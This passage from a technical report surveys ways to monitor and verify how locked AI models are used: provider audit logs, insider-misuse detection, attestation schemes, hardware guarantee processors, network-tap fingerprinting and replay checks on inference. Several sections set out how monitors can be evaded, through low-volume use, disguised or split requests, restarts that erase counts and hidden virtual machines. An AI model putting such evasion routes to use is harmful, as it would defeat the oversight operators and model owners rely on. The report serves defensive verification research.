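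Google makes a similar distinction. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform audit logging information* lists tuning jobs, model deployments and model exports among the actions recorded in a log that customers can't disable. Individual requests to a deployed model appear only in an optional log. Recording the text of prompts and answers requires a separate setting, which is off by default, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*.

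| Log | On by default? | What it contains | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS CloudTrail, inference through bedrock-runtime | Yes | Caller, time, internet address and model; no prompt in AWS's sample entry | 90 days, or longer if the customer sets up a trail |
| AWS CloudTrail, fine-tuning through bedrock-mantle | Yes | Caller, time, base model, training file and method | The same |
| AWS CloudTrail, inference through bedrock-mantle | No | Caller, time, internet address and model | The customer decides |
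| AWS model invocation logs, bedrock-runtime only | No | Prompts, answers, caller and token counts | The customer decides |
| Google administrator log | Yes, always | Tuning jobs, deployments and exports | 400 days |
| Google request-response log | No | Prompts and answers, or a sample of them | The customer decides |

Text logs can have gaps even when a customer turns them on. Google Cloud lets customers record only a fraction of requests to save on storage, and it doesn't record any exchange larger than 10 megabytes. For Claude models, text logging works only at regional endpoints, so the text of requests sent through Google's global endpoint isn't recorded. At AWS, the log of decisions by Bedrock's own safety filters is also optional, so an investigator may be unable to tell whether a filter blocked someone repeatedly.

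The default logs are fairly hard for a customer's own staff to erase. AWS's *How CloudTrail works* describes the 90-day history as immutable. An administrator can stop or delete a longer-lasting trail, but AWS says the last 90 days of activity remain visible. A company with several accounts can also use a central account to set up a trail that administrators of the other accounts can't change. Switching off the text logs leaves an entry in CloudTrail, and *Amazon Bedrock model invocations disabled*, from the monitoring company Datadog, describes a rule that looks for this entry. An alarm like this costs little and is useful because there are few good reasons to stop recording, especially at night.

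Providers may also keep their own copies of prompts to look for abuse. In his survey of vendors' documentation from May 2026, Ansari found that OpenAI kept these logs for 30 days by default, while Google kept them for 90 days, or 60 for certain advanced models. Under Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, Google stores the text for those advanced models outside the customer's account, where automated tools and, if necessary, authorised staff can review it. A customer's dishonest employee can't delete this copy, so it protects against them better than any log the customer keeps. However, Google's own staff could misuse their access to it. Google Cloud logs its staff's access to customers' data, but there are exceptions, including one for customers who run inference in their own custom containers.

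All these defaults apply to models in the providers' data centres. For a locked model on a customer's premises, the owner has to negotiate its own logging arrangements and should settle who holds the logs before releasing the key.

### Patient insiders

Anomaly detection software learns an account's normal activity and flags departures from it. CloudTrail has an optional feature that learns an account's usual rate of calls and errors. AWS's GuardDuty looks for suspicious combinations of events, such as a user logging in from a new location and then removing a model's safety filters. These tools should be good at catching someone who resells access to a model, because resale produces heavy traffic at odd hours.

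Monitoring software is much less likely to catch an employee who works normal hours from their usual desk and asks a few extra questions a week. The unauthorised users of Claude Mythos Preview reportedly kept their use light, and they still had access two weeks later. Someone planning to misuse a model can also increase their use slowly, so that the software treats the higher level as normal.

Content classifiers analyze the text instead. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's approach to detecting misuse, which can combine classifiers that estimate the probability of harm, signals from inside the model, and people who read samples of the output. A user who often triggers the monitors may face restrictions. Such monitoring can catch an insider who asks for something plainly prohibited, but it's much less useful when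 the request could be part of the insider's job. If an engineer on a bank's security team asks the model to find flaws in software, the text alone may not show whether they plan to fix the flaws or exploit them.

Rare misuse also gets lost among false alarms. Suppose 2,000 employees each send 500 requests a day, and a classifier wrongly flags one harmless request in a thousand, producing 1,000 false alarms a day. If an insider sends five prohibited requests and the classifier catches four, reviewers have to find those four among 1,004 alarms. Counting alarms by employee helps reveal an insider who sends many prohibited requests in a short time. But the average honest employee will have 2.5 false alarms in a five-day week, so an insider who sends one prohibited request a week won't stand out.

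Reviewers would do better with information that the logged text doesn't contain. If each request for a sensitive task has to name an approved project, they can ask the project's manager whether the work makes sense. Random checks by someone from another team would catch some misuse and may discourage more. Both measures take staff time, so an operator would probably limit them to the model's most dangerous abilities.

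None of this works well if the operator is dishonest, because it would be monitoring itself. Ansari considered 20 ways of governing models in use and found that commercial technology existed for 15 of them, but they counted as ready only when the deployer, the company running the model, cooperated. None of the 20 was adequate against a state-level deployer with strong technical abilities.

### The privacy cost of content logs

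A log of prompts and answers can contain medical records, legal advice, unreleased products and employees' private worries. Many customers choose a locked model on their own premises so that no outsider sees this information. The log is another copy that an intruder can steal, and an employer can use it to monitor staff for reasons unrelated to safety. Ansari points out that monitoring individual requests affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring training does not, and that the law in this area is underdeveloped.

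Customers have already objected to having their data kept. In June 2026, Anthropic required prompts and answers for its most capable models to be kept for at least 30 days, even for customers who wanted nothing kept. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, this overrode agreements that some customers had already negotiated. Anthropic said it would log all human access to the data and use it only for safety. Within three months it had changed course, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. That headline is stronger than the description on Anthropic's own page, which says customers can keep the monitoring data in cloud infrastructure they control under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system Anthropic planned to introduce in phases from autumn 2026.

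Leaving the records with the operator answers a customer's worry about Anthropic reading its data, but it would be a poor way to catch a dishonest operator, because the operator would hold the evidence against itself. If hourly roots were sent to an outside witness, the operator could still destroy the records, but the owner would know it had done so.

Recording less is one way to reduce the loss of privacy. A minimal log could keep the credential, time, model and number of tokens, and leave out the text. *Monitor bedrock-mantle inference using CloudWatch metrics* describes similar figures that AWS already publishes without the text. A minimal log would be enough to expose the night-time job, which showed up through tickets and token counts, but not an employee who sends prohibited prompts through the proper channel. Even a minimal log can reveal sensitive facts, such as which legal team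 is working late. It can also pick up text by accident. AWS warns customers not to put secrets in the optional labels they attach to requests, because CloudTrail copies those labels exactly.

Sealed records keep the text but encrypt it. The operator and the model's owner could each hold part of the key, so that neither could read the records alone. A classifier would examine each exchange before the system sealed it, and investigators would open the record only after an alarm. A patient insider could escape notice by making requests that cause no alarm and therefore stay sealed. Opening a small random sample would help, but it would reduce everyone's privacy. A dishonest operator could also refuse to provide its part of the key, so the contract should let the owner stop releasing the model's decryption key if that happens.

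Keeping logs for a limited time reduces how much an intruder can steal at once, but it works best when somebody notices misuse quickly. By the time DigiNotar discovered its intruders, a 30-day log would have lost the record of their first two days, and it would have lost most of the first ShadowRay campaign. An operator could delete the text after 30 days and keep the token counts and hashes for several years, which would preserve the evidence of an unexplained job with little loss of privacy. The operator should mix a random number into each hash and delete that number along with the text. Otherwise, someone could guess what a short prompt said, hash the guess and check whether it matched.

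## What can attestation prove about how a model is used?

Ordinary attestation proves that a machine loaded an approved program, but not that the model did only permitted work. Usage attestation is signed evidence of what a model was used for. Researchers have proposed ways to produce it that range from a signed record of each answer to a separate processor that monitors the AI chip.

### From approved software to permitted work

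If the bank from the earlier examples attests its machine at 09:00 and again at 17:00, both statements will describe the same program, whatever the model did in between. To show how the model was used during those hours, the program would have to add information about its work to the signed statement.

| Added to the statement | What the owner can then check | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes of the base model and every adapter | Which model answered | What people did with the answers |
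| Hash of the policy in force: system prompt, filters and exempt callers | Which rules applied | Whether the rules catch what they should |
| Number of requests and tokens | Whether the log has the right number of entries | What the requests were about |
| Latest hash of the request log | Whether anyone has since altered or removed an entry | Whether each entry was true when written |
| The verifier's random number and the period covered | Whether the statement is current | What happened outside that period |

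Intel TDX's attestation report has a field that the running program can fill. The hardware authenticates this field along with the program's measurement, but doesn't check whether its contents are true. If the program writes that it answered 750 requests, the signed report will contain that number, so the count is only as reliable as the program.

The request count and the log are most useful together. If the count is 41,200 at 10:00 and 41,950 at 11:00, the log should have grown by exactly 750 entries, and a short Merkle proof can show that the log still contains every entry it had at 10:00. To hide a request, an operator would have to remove it from both the count and the log, which means changing or exploiting the measured program.

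Each statement covers only one running copy of the program. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, an essay written for a Machine Intelligence Research Institute fellowship, Gloria Z (2026) points out that the hypervisor could start a second virtual machine that bypasses all monitoring. Neither virtual machine can detect the other. An unapproved program in the second one wouldn't get the locked model's key, but the operator could run a second copy of the approved program there and withhold its statements. The owner could check the key-release log for this. Every release should begin an unbroken series of hourly statements, and a release without any should raise an alarm.

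Restarts make this harder because they erase the count and the latest hash from the machine's memory. An operator could restart a machine at 10:55 to erase the record of its activity since 10:00. The key-release authority could demand the final statement from the previous run before releasing the key again, but a machine that really crashed won't have one. More frequent statements would shorten the unexplained gap.

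### PAL\*M's signed record of each operation

In attested inference, a model runs inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), and an outside verifier can link an answer to a particular model and configuration. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this and also covers training, fine-tuning and testing. The paper calls this property attestation because it proves a relationship between an operation's inputs and outputs.

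1. Someone requests an operation, such as answering a question, and includes a random number.
2. The program in the TEE loads the model and the other inputs and hashes them. The operator can't swap them afterwards, because they are in protected memory.
3. The program runs the operation, hashes the output and collects the GPU's own attestation.
4. It puts the operation's name, the random number and the hashes into the free field of Intel's report. The processor adds the program's measurement and an authentication code that other software can't forge.
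5. A separate Intel component checks the code and turns the report into a signed statement, which anyone with the public key can verify.
6. The verifier compares the hashes with reference values from an authority it trusts.

For a single answer, the attestation statement contains hashes of the question, the answer, the model and the tokenizer (the software that divides text into tokens). For an answer within a conversation, it also contains a hash of the conversation so far. The verifier doesn't need the model's weights. An investigator who later obtains the text can use the hashes to check whether it has been edited.

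A fine-tuning statement covers the original model, the training settings, any data and starting adapter, and the resulting model. Verifiers can chain statements together. If the model hash in an inference statement matches the hash of the resulting model in a fine-tuning statement, the answer came from that tuned model.

The chain has a gap when a server keeps an adapter separate from the base model, because the definitions for inference don't list adapters. A developer would have to add the adapter to the definitions or hash it and the base model as a single model. The definitions don't list safety filters either. Developers can fix both gaps because Chantasantitam and colleagues designed the system to let them add new measurements.

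Training data needs a different kind of hash. A large dataset often stays on an ordinary disk, where the operator could alter a record after the program has checked it. The program therefore hashes each record as it reads it. But training software reads records in random order, and an ordinary hash chain would give a different result each time. Chantasantitam and colleagues instead turn each record, d, and its position in the dataset, i, into a large number, h(d, i), and multiply these numbers together using arithmetic modulo a large prime, q:

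H = h(d₁, 1) × h(d₂, 2) × … × h(dₙ, n) mod q

Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so reading the records in random order doesn't change H. If the operator replaces a record, or supplies record 7 when the program asks for record 4, H will change.

Chantasantitam and colleagues tested a prototype on one NVIDIA H100 with models of up to eight billion parameters. The extra measurements made fine-tuning at most about 2% slower than confidential mode alone on the same machine. Inference slowed more. When isolated questions each had their own proof, the running time for Llama-3.1-8B rose from 14.5 to 43.3 seconds. For a session of 50 questions, it rose from 227 to 256 seconds, or 13%. The measurements took 27 to 28 seconds in both tests, which suggests that most of that time went on hashing the 15-gigabyte model. At that rate, hashing a terabyte would take about half an hour, so the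 operator of a large service would want to hash the model once when it loads, keep the model in protected memory and reuse the hash.

A proof in Tamarin, a tool for proving properties of security protocols, also shows that someone who controls the host can't forge or replay the evidence. The proof assumes that attackers can't extract the hardware's secrets. Its threat model excludes physical attacks and side channels, either of which could let an attacker forge a statement.

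PAL\*M proves that a particular model gave a particular answer, but not that the request was permitted or that the model answered no other requests. An intruder who wants to misuse the model has no reason to ask for a proof, so the approved program would have to produce one for every request.

### Workload certificates

A workload certificate is a signed record of a particular piece of work. Harack and colleagues, among others, have proposed such certificates for checking international agreements on AI. Ansari assesses a version in which every answer comes with a certificate linking it to the input, the model's weights and the TEE's configuration. Anyone with the model's published fingerprint could check the certificate without access to the machine.

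None of the four vendors he examined offers this. The closest products sign only part of the process. Anthropic signs Claude's reasoning so that, when a customer's software sends the reasoning back, Anthropic's service can confirm that Claude produced it. Google does something similar with Gemini. These signatures protect the provider's service from altered text, but they don't give an outsider a certificate for the whole exchange.

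In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a working paper mostly by RAND researchers, Baker, Kulp and colleagues consider chips that log traces of their own activity for confidential analysis. They think security features built into chips could eventually have the smallest margin of error of the methods they studied. But a verifier would still have to work out from the trace which code ran and where the model and data were, even if the operator had disguised the work. They list this as an open problem, along with the risk that a state won't trust a rival's chip supplier.

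The paper concerns thousands of chips running for several months. That scale suits a treaty that limits large training runs, but misusing a model on the hardware it is locked to may need only a few machines for a weekend.

Baker and colleagues also separate checking declared work from finding undeclared work. A certificate lets the operator prove what a declared job was, but it helps find undeclared work only if something else shows how many certificates there should be. For a locked model, the key-release log could show which machines should be producing certificates, but not how many each should produce.

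### Guarantee processors

A separate processor monitoring the AI chip could provide evidence that does not depend on trusting the inference server. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose placing a "guarantee processor" next to each AI chip, or each small group of chips, inside a tamper-proof enclosure. They call the combination a flexHEG. The processor would sit between the chip and everything else, with access to all data and instructions entering or leaving the chip. It could sign statements about the chip's work and, if its owners chose, block work that broke a set of rules. The design would be open source so that parties that distrust each other could inspect it.

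In one proposed use, similar to hardware locking, a developer could allow its model to run only on certain flexHEG devices and only with particular safeguards. The guarantee processor could also require regular firmware updates, for example every three months, and block the chip if an update didn't arrive. This would limit how long an operator could keep using outdated rules.

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, compare ways to build it:

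- Building it into new chips would give the best security and access to data. They estimate that such chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier development, counting from when a manufacturer starts work.
- Adding a device to existing chips would be quicker, but an attacker might find it easier to detach. A promising place for it is the network card that connects the chip to others.
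- New firmware or software would be quickest of all. It relies on the security the chip already has, and firmware changes generally need the manufacturer's signature.

The enclosure could either show evidence of tampering or respond to it by permanently disabling the chip. Evidence is enough to check past work, but a promise about future work requires an enclosure that disables the chip, because an operator who no longer cares about being caught could break in. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an added cost of 1% to 2% would ordinarily be acceptable, rising to 5% if regulations required it.

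A guarantee processor would be good at measuring how much a chip is used. For example, it could report that a chip worked for two hours when the server's log shows no requests. Determining what the chip was used for is much harder, because the traffic to a chip consists largely of numbers. The processor would need either its own safety classifier or a trustworthy link to one elsewhere to do this.

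### Secure weight modules

A secure weight module would protect a model by removing most of the software around it. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) describes a proposed device that stores the model's weights and runs the model inside one tamper-resistant boundary. It would have no operating system, hypervisor or drivers, and would expose only a small interface for inference and perhaps a few other functions. An ordinary TEE depends on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one of them can expose the weights.

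The module's memory would have one area that accepts the weights only once and another for inputs and outputs. Fixed pathways between them would keep weights out of the output area, and an independent monitor would raise a fault if the chip performed an operation that wasn't on its permitted list. Because the chip would be much simpler than an ordinary GPU, engineers might be able to prove mathematically that it has certain security properties.

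This design seems to rule out fine-tuning in place, since an intruder couldn't rewrite the weights or load training code. An owner who wanted adapters would have to ask for a way to load them, which an intruder could then use too. The module would still answer prompts. Gekker and colleagues suggest limiting the detail in its outputs, adding noise and monitoring query patterns, but these measures are meant to prevent someone from reconstructing the weights from the answers. A person who wants one dangerous answer wouldn't need to send enough queries to look suspicious.

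The industry leaders, officials and experts consulted for the agenda ranked the module eighth in importance. Gekker works for Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), which could gain from some of the agenda's other recommendations, such as those on security audits.

### A monitor that releases only a verdict

The proposals so far barely cover how to determine whether a request is allowed. A monitor inside the TEE could read each request without showing it to anyone. In the arrangement Gloria Z describes, safety classifiers check every input, and a flagged request goes to another private system, which makes the final decision under its own privacy rules. Neither the provider nor an auditor has to read the text. The auditor reviews the code and checks that both systems are running it. Only a request number and a verdict, such as "permitted" or "prohibited", need to leave the TEE.

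The measurement has to cover everything that can change the monitor's behaviour, including feature flags, environment variables and start-up arguments, which can alter what a program does without changing its code. Gloria Z cites an audit of WhatsApp's private AI system by the security company Trail of Bits, which found that incomplete measurement caused vulnerabilities. Tinfoil, which sells private inference, addresses this by measuring a start-up command that commits the machine to a particular configuration file. A small program that runs first enforces that configuration.

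#### Who approves the rules

The model's owner wants rules that catch misuse, but the customer also needs a say in them, because a rule can reveal private information. If the owner could add a rule that flags any mention of a merger, it would learn from the verdicts that the bank was planning one. An owner who could change the rules every hour could learn a great deal from yes-or-no verdicts.

Petrie and colleagues leave open who makes the rules, which could be anyone from the chip's owner alone to a group of states voting together. In the technical report, a device accepts an update only if enough of the stakeholders named in advance have approved it, and different kinds of update can need different approvals. An update can also change the rules for approving later updates. Such a change should need the widest agreement, because a majority could otherwise use it to exclude the other stakeholders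 from later decisions.

For the bank's model, the owner and the bank could both be required to sign every new set of rules, and the attested statement could include the rules' hash. Written rules are fairly easy to review, but neither side can tell from a classifier's parameters what it will flag, so they would have to test it on an agreed set of examples before signing. They could also limit how often the rules change and release daily totals instead of a verdict for each request. Daily totals protect employees' privacy but make it harder to find the person responsible for misuse.

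#### How to handle its errors

Petrie and Aarne list infrequent false alarms among their design goals but don't set a rate. If a second private model cleared 95% of the 1,000 daily false alarms in the earlier example, 50 would remain, which a small team could handle. If it also confirmed 90% of the genuine alarms, the two models together would catch 72% of prohibited requests, down from the first model's 80%. The two models may also make the same mistakes, especially if one company trained both on similar data.

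Someone still has to deal with the remaining 50 false alarms. The system could let each affected employee either accept the block or show the request to a human reviewer. This keeps the text private by default, and an honest employee with urgent work can appeal. An insider would accept the block and try different wording, so repeated blocks on one account should lead to a review.

Missed requests are harder to count, because nobody reads the traffic that the monitor passes. The owner could send known prohibited requests from ordinary accounts and count how many the monitor passes. If it passes 20 out of 100, it misses about a fifth of requests like those. The result is weaker evidence of how many requests it would miss from an intruder who words them differently.

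The parties also have to decide what actions a verdict can trigger. A mistaken verdict does much more harm if it stops a bank's whole service than if it blocks one answer. Baker and colleagues advise caution with verification systems that can also enforce rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. For a locked model, the monitor could block single answers automatically, while people decide whether to withdraw the key.

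### Testing the proposals against three kinds of misuse

The table shows how each proposal performs against an intruder who exploits a flaw in approved software, a corrupt administrator who controls key release, and an insider who presents a prohibited request as permitted work. All three cases assume that the hardware's signing keys are still secret.

| Proposal | Exploited flaw | Corrupt key-release administrator | Disguised request |
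|---|---|---|---|
| Attested inference | Fails, because the launch evidence doesn't change | Fails if the verifier relies on the administrator's list of approved programs | No help |
| PAL\*M | Fails, because the intruder can supply false hashes or skip the proof | Helps if the verifier's reference values come from someone else | Preserves evidence for a later investigation |
| Workload certificates | Fail if the flawed program writes them | The same as for PAL\*M | The same as for PAL\*M |
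| Guarantee processor | Helps, unless the flaw is in its own software | Helps if rule changes need several approvals | Depends on its rules |
| Secure weight module | Protects the weights, but the intruder can still send prompts | Depends on who manages the keys, which is unsettled | No help |
| Monitor inside a TEE | Fails if the monitor shares the flawed program | Fails if the administrator can approve a program without the monitor | Catches some |

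An exploited server is the hardest case for any safeguard that runs in software. Chantasantitam and colleagues prove that nobody outside the TEE can tamper with the evidence, but an intruder inside the measured program can write anything into the report. Running the monitor in a separate virtual machine would keep its count of the requests it receives accurate. However, the intruder could still create prompts inside the server that never pass through the monitor, so the count would understate the model's total use. A guarantee processor has the advantage here because even those prompts have to reach the chip.

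The corrupt administrator could approve an altered program that reports false counts. The owner can catch this by keeping a separate list of approved programs and checking the evidence for measurements that don't match it. The administrator could instead release the key to a program that produces no usage evidence. Comparing the key-release log with the usage statements would expose that, but only if the administrator can't edit the log. With a secure weight module, the administrator might be able to send the weights to a machine that isn't a module, where none of the module's protections would apply.

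Attestation evidence may be accurate and still not expose a disguised request. When the bank's security engineer asks for flaws in software, the statement will correctly record an approved model, an approved policy and a permitted request, whatever the engineer plans to do with the answer. An insider can also split a prohibited task into ten harmless-looking pieces. A monitor that checks the whole conversation is more likely to detect this, but it has to keep more private text in memory, and the insider can spread the pieces over several accounts. PAL\*M's hash of the conversation could at least stop the insider from passing off an edited transcript to investigators, provided somebody kept the original statement.

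### What is in service, and how ready is the rest?

Gloria Z names Apple, WhatsApp, Google and Tinfoil as companies that already use attestation for private inference, to prove to customers that nobody can read their data. She argues that verifying a usage policy is a relatively small step from there, since an auditor would check the same kind of attestation for a different property. That is reasonable for the attestation itself, but the monitor, the rules and the reconciliation with other records would still be new work. Customers who bought the product for privacy may also not welcome the monitoring.

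| Proposal | Status | Ansari's readiness rating |
|---|---|---|
| Attested inference | Products in service, mainly for privacy | Near-term |
| Signed reasoning and tool calls | In service at Anthropic and Google | Currently deployable |
| PAL\*M | Prototype on one machine | Not rated separately |
| Certificate for each output | Research | Requires R&D |
| Guarantee processor | Design | Not rated |
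| Secure weight module | Design, several years from production | Not rated |

Ansari's scale has four levels. "Currently deployable" means a major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially, although it may not be good enough for a regulator. "Near-term" means the technology exists but needs two to three years of integration or expansion. "Requires R&D" means important parts are missing and may take five to ten years, and "speculative" means no production version exists. He rates the 15 mechanisms already mentioned as currently deployable, two others as near-term, two as requiring R&D and one as speculative.

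He based his near-term rating for attested inference on May 2026 documentation for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon Bedrock, which is why it seems to conflict with the products already in service. Google and Amazon had the necessary hardware, but none of the four let customers verify a TEE through its ordinary interface for using models. He attributes this to product decisions, not missing technology.

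Ansari then rated each mechanism against 12 kinds of adversary, which combine three levels of capability with four roles: developer, deployer, user and fine-tuner. Thirteen mechanisms are adequate against a user with few resources, but only three against a highly capable one. None is adequate against a state-level deployer, though attested inference, signed tool calls and limits on request rates are partly effective. The other 17 are inadequate. The result for attested inference is especially discouraging because Ansari rated it as if providers had already built it into their products.

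A second person independently rated the readiness of seven of the 20 mechanisms. The two raters agreed on five and differed by one level on the other two, both of which the second rater judged more cautiously. Ansari reports a weighted kappa of 0.74, where kappa measures agreement beyond chance and 1 is perfect. The weighted version gives little weight to small disagreements. Without the weighting, kappa falls to 0.53, which is moderate. With only seven mechanisms, one more disagreement could have changed either figure considerably.

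That check covered only readiness, so the ratings against state-level deployers appear to rest on Ansari's judgement alone. The judgement is plausible, because such a deployer physically holds the chips and, as Gloria Z notes, may have influence over the companies that make them. It could use either advantage to attack the signing keys that all of this evidence depends on.

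## Can recorded network traffic expose undeclared requests?

Recorded traffic can expose an undeclared request if the answer leaves through a monitored cable and someone later checks that part of the record. The record comes from equipment on the cables outside the machine, whereas a workload certificate describes a job from inside it and is only as reliable as the secrets in the machine's chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a traffic-recording system for checking international agreements on AI. The system tests whether the traffic fits the declared workload, meaning the work that the operator says its chips are doing.

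### From the cable to the replay facility

A network tap copies whatever passes along a cable. The full scheme has six steps:

1. The operator routes every link between its cluster and the outside world through a gateway device fitted with taps. Somebody has to monitor the site to make sure no other link exists.
2. The device removes places where the operator could hide a signal. It overwrites spare fields in each packet (a small unit of network data) and sends the packets out on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries little information. Where a field needs a random value, both parties contribute to it and neither can choose the result.
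3. The device hashes the contents of each group of packets and sends the hash to the verifier. Both parties can record when it arrives.
4. The operator stores the original prompts and answers for as long as the agreement requires. The verifier holds only hashes.
5. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the operator must send the matching originals to a facility that both parties trust.
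6. The facility runs the prompts through the declared model again, rebuilds the packets and hashes them. If the hash matches, the operator's record of that traffic is true. The verifier learns the result without reading the text.

Suppose each hash covers 150 packets, each packet carries one token, and two prompts produce answers of 120 and 70 tokens. The first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second. If the verifier challenges that hash, the operator has to supply both prompts and both answers.

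An optical splitter, which divides a beam of light without a processor, gives the operator a copy of everything the verifier receives, so the operator can confirm that only hashes leave the site. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya adds that a tap can be simple enough to inspect physically if it only collects evidence and leaves the analysis to a separate cluster.

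Hashes can still reveal very short messages. If each hash covered a single token, the verifier could hash all of the roughly 200,000 tokens in a model's vocabulary and see which one matched. Cankaya and colleagues suggest sending at least ten tokens at a time or hashing packets in larger groups.

Encryption also makes a locked model's recorded traffic harder to read. If traffic reaches the device encrypted, the operator has to store the session keys so that the facility can read the recording later. But in a system like Cohere's, requests stay encrypted until they reach the trusted execution environment (TEE), so the operator never has the keys and the program in the TEE would have to save them.

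### Which parts exist

Cankaya and colleagues published a design in April 2026 and ran a software simulation of it. They wrote that "empirical validation of the setup is still required".

| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| Taps that timestamp traffic | In service, for example at the German stock exchange |
| Rewriting and re-timing packets | Other researchers have built devices that do this at 100 gigabits per second |
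| The complete gateway device | Design, with a Python simulation at about 39 megabits per second |
| The operator's storage | Cost estimate |
| Random challenges | Outline of a workflow |
| Replay facility | Left to other research |
| Monitoring the site for hidden links | Left to other research |

They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, though the replay facility may take longer. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a scheme with special hardware in data centres and a mutually verified facility is possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort.

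Storing the traffic looks affordable. For a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the operator would store up to 1,260 petabytes a year on about €22.5 million of hard drives, less than 1% of the data centre's cost. The estimate is deliberately high because it assumes a separate 200-byte wrapper for each token. On the same assumptions, a bank with 16 GPUs would fill about 200 terabytes a year, or eight drives. The bank would also keep every employee's prompts, which carries the same privacy risks as any other content log.

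### How many checks are enough?

Replaying everything would take about as much computing as the original work, so the verifier checks a sample. If a fraction p of the records is false, one random check has a 1 − p chance of missing the false ones. The chance that k checks find at least one is therefore:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The total number of records doesn't matter as long as it is much larger than k.

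| False records | 3,200 checks | 32,000 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 96% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 27% | 96% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.3% | 3% |

The first row suits a treaty, because a state that wants to hide a large project must misreport a noticeable share of its work. The last row is closer to misuse in place. The 2,000 employees in the earlier example send a million requests a day, so a single hidden request is one in a million. To have a 95% chance of finding it, the verifier would have to replay 950,000 of that day's records. If the intruder sent one request every working day for a year, 3,200 checks a day would have about a 55% chance of catching at least one, possibly months after the first request.

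### Why an honest replay can differ

The same model can give different answers to the same prompt for two reasons. The first is that most services deliberately choose each token partly at random. The operator can record the random seed, which is the number the software uses to generate these choices, so that the replay facility can reuse it.

Rounding is harder to deal with. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which rounds to 101. A GPU adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order depends on the chip, the software and how many requests the server is processing together. The differences are tiny, but when two tokens have almost equal scores, they can change which one the model picks. Every later token is then based on different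 text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large Qwen model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, with no random choices, and produced 80 different outputs.

This matters for the sixth step, because changing a single token changes the hash. A facility could avoid the problem by splitting the step in two, first hashing the operator's stored answer, which must match exactly, and then testing whether the declared model could plausibly have produced that answer.

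### Comparing tokens under a shared seed

Karvonen and colleagues designed a method called Token-DiFR for the second test. The verifier feeds the prompt and the recorded answer through the model together rather than generating a new answer. This gives the model's scores at every position and is often three to five times faster than generating the text. Each position is judged on the recorded text before it, so an early difference can't distort the rest of the comparison.

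At each position, every possible token i gets a total score:

z(i) = l(i) + T × g(i)

Here l(i) is the model's score for the token, g(i) is a random number produced from the shared seed, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how varied the answers are. The software picks the token with the highest total. The verifier calculates the same totals and measures how far the recorded token's total falls below the highest one. Suppose "loan" has the highest total, 7.31. If the recorded token is "credit", with a total of 7.30, rounding could explain the gap of 0.01. If it is "river", with a total of 3.10, rounding probably couldn't explain the gap of 4.21. The verifier averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the result with honest runs.

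Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, using about a million output tokens for each configuration. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly. They then changed one setting at a time to test whether the method would detect the change. The table gives the AUC scores for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

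| Change | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong random seed | 0.9999 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| Model compressed to 4 bits | 0.9776 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| Working memory compressed to 8 bits | 0.8317 | 0.9786 | 1.0000 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.5284 | 0.6235 | 0.7688 |

The temperature change was hard to detect when the honest runs came from several kinds of GPU. When the verifier used the same GPU type and software as the operator, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it.

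A mismatch can also have an innocent cause. When Karvonen and colleagues checked five public services that offered the same Llama model, two differed from the reference partly because they used an older template for formatting prompts. An operator's records would need to include the template and the system prompt, or honest work could produce a mismatch.

The method requires the model's weights, so a facility that replays a locked model's traffic would also need the decryption key. The model's owner, which already has the weights, could run the facility, but the customer would want proof that nobody there could read the prompts. Karvonen and colleagues also did not test speculative decoding, a common way to speed up inference in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to accept or reject.

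### Later work on inexact matches

In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), Cankaya argues that most of the apparent noise is predictable. Repeated runs matched to the last bit when he fixed the GPU type, the model file, the software versions, how work was divided between GPUs and the number of requests in each batch. The exceptions came from a few routines for compressed models that add numbers in whatever order they arrive.

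He also wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates the GPUs' rounding. For a small Qwen model, it reproduced every intermediate value in most tests. It also matched an H100 in confidential-computing mode on inputs of 250 tokens or more, which is encouraging for locked models. With 100-token inputs on the H100, it failed at one stage, where NVIDIA's library switched to a proprietary routine. The program handles only NVIDIA chips. It doesn't cover training, and it doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token and include most of the largest models.

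Cankaya's figures imply that 3,200 checks a day on a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token would need roughly 30 server processors. A bank could afford that, but only for the sample sizes in the first column of the table above.

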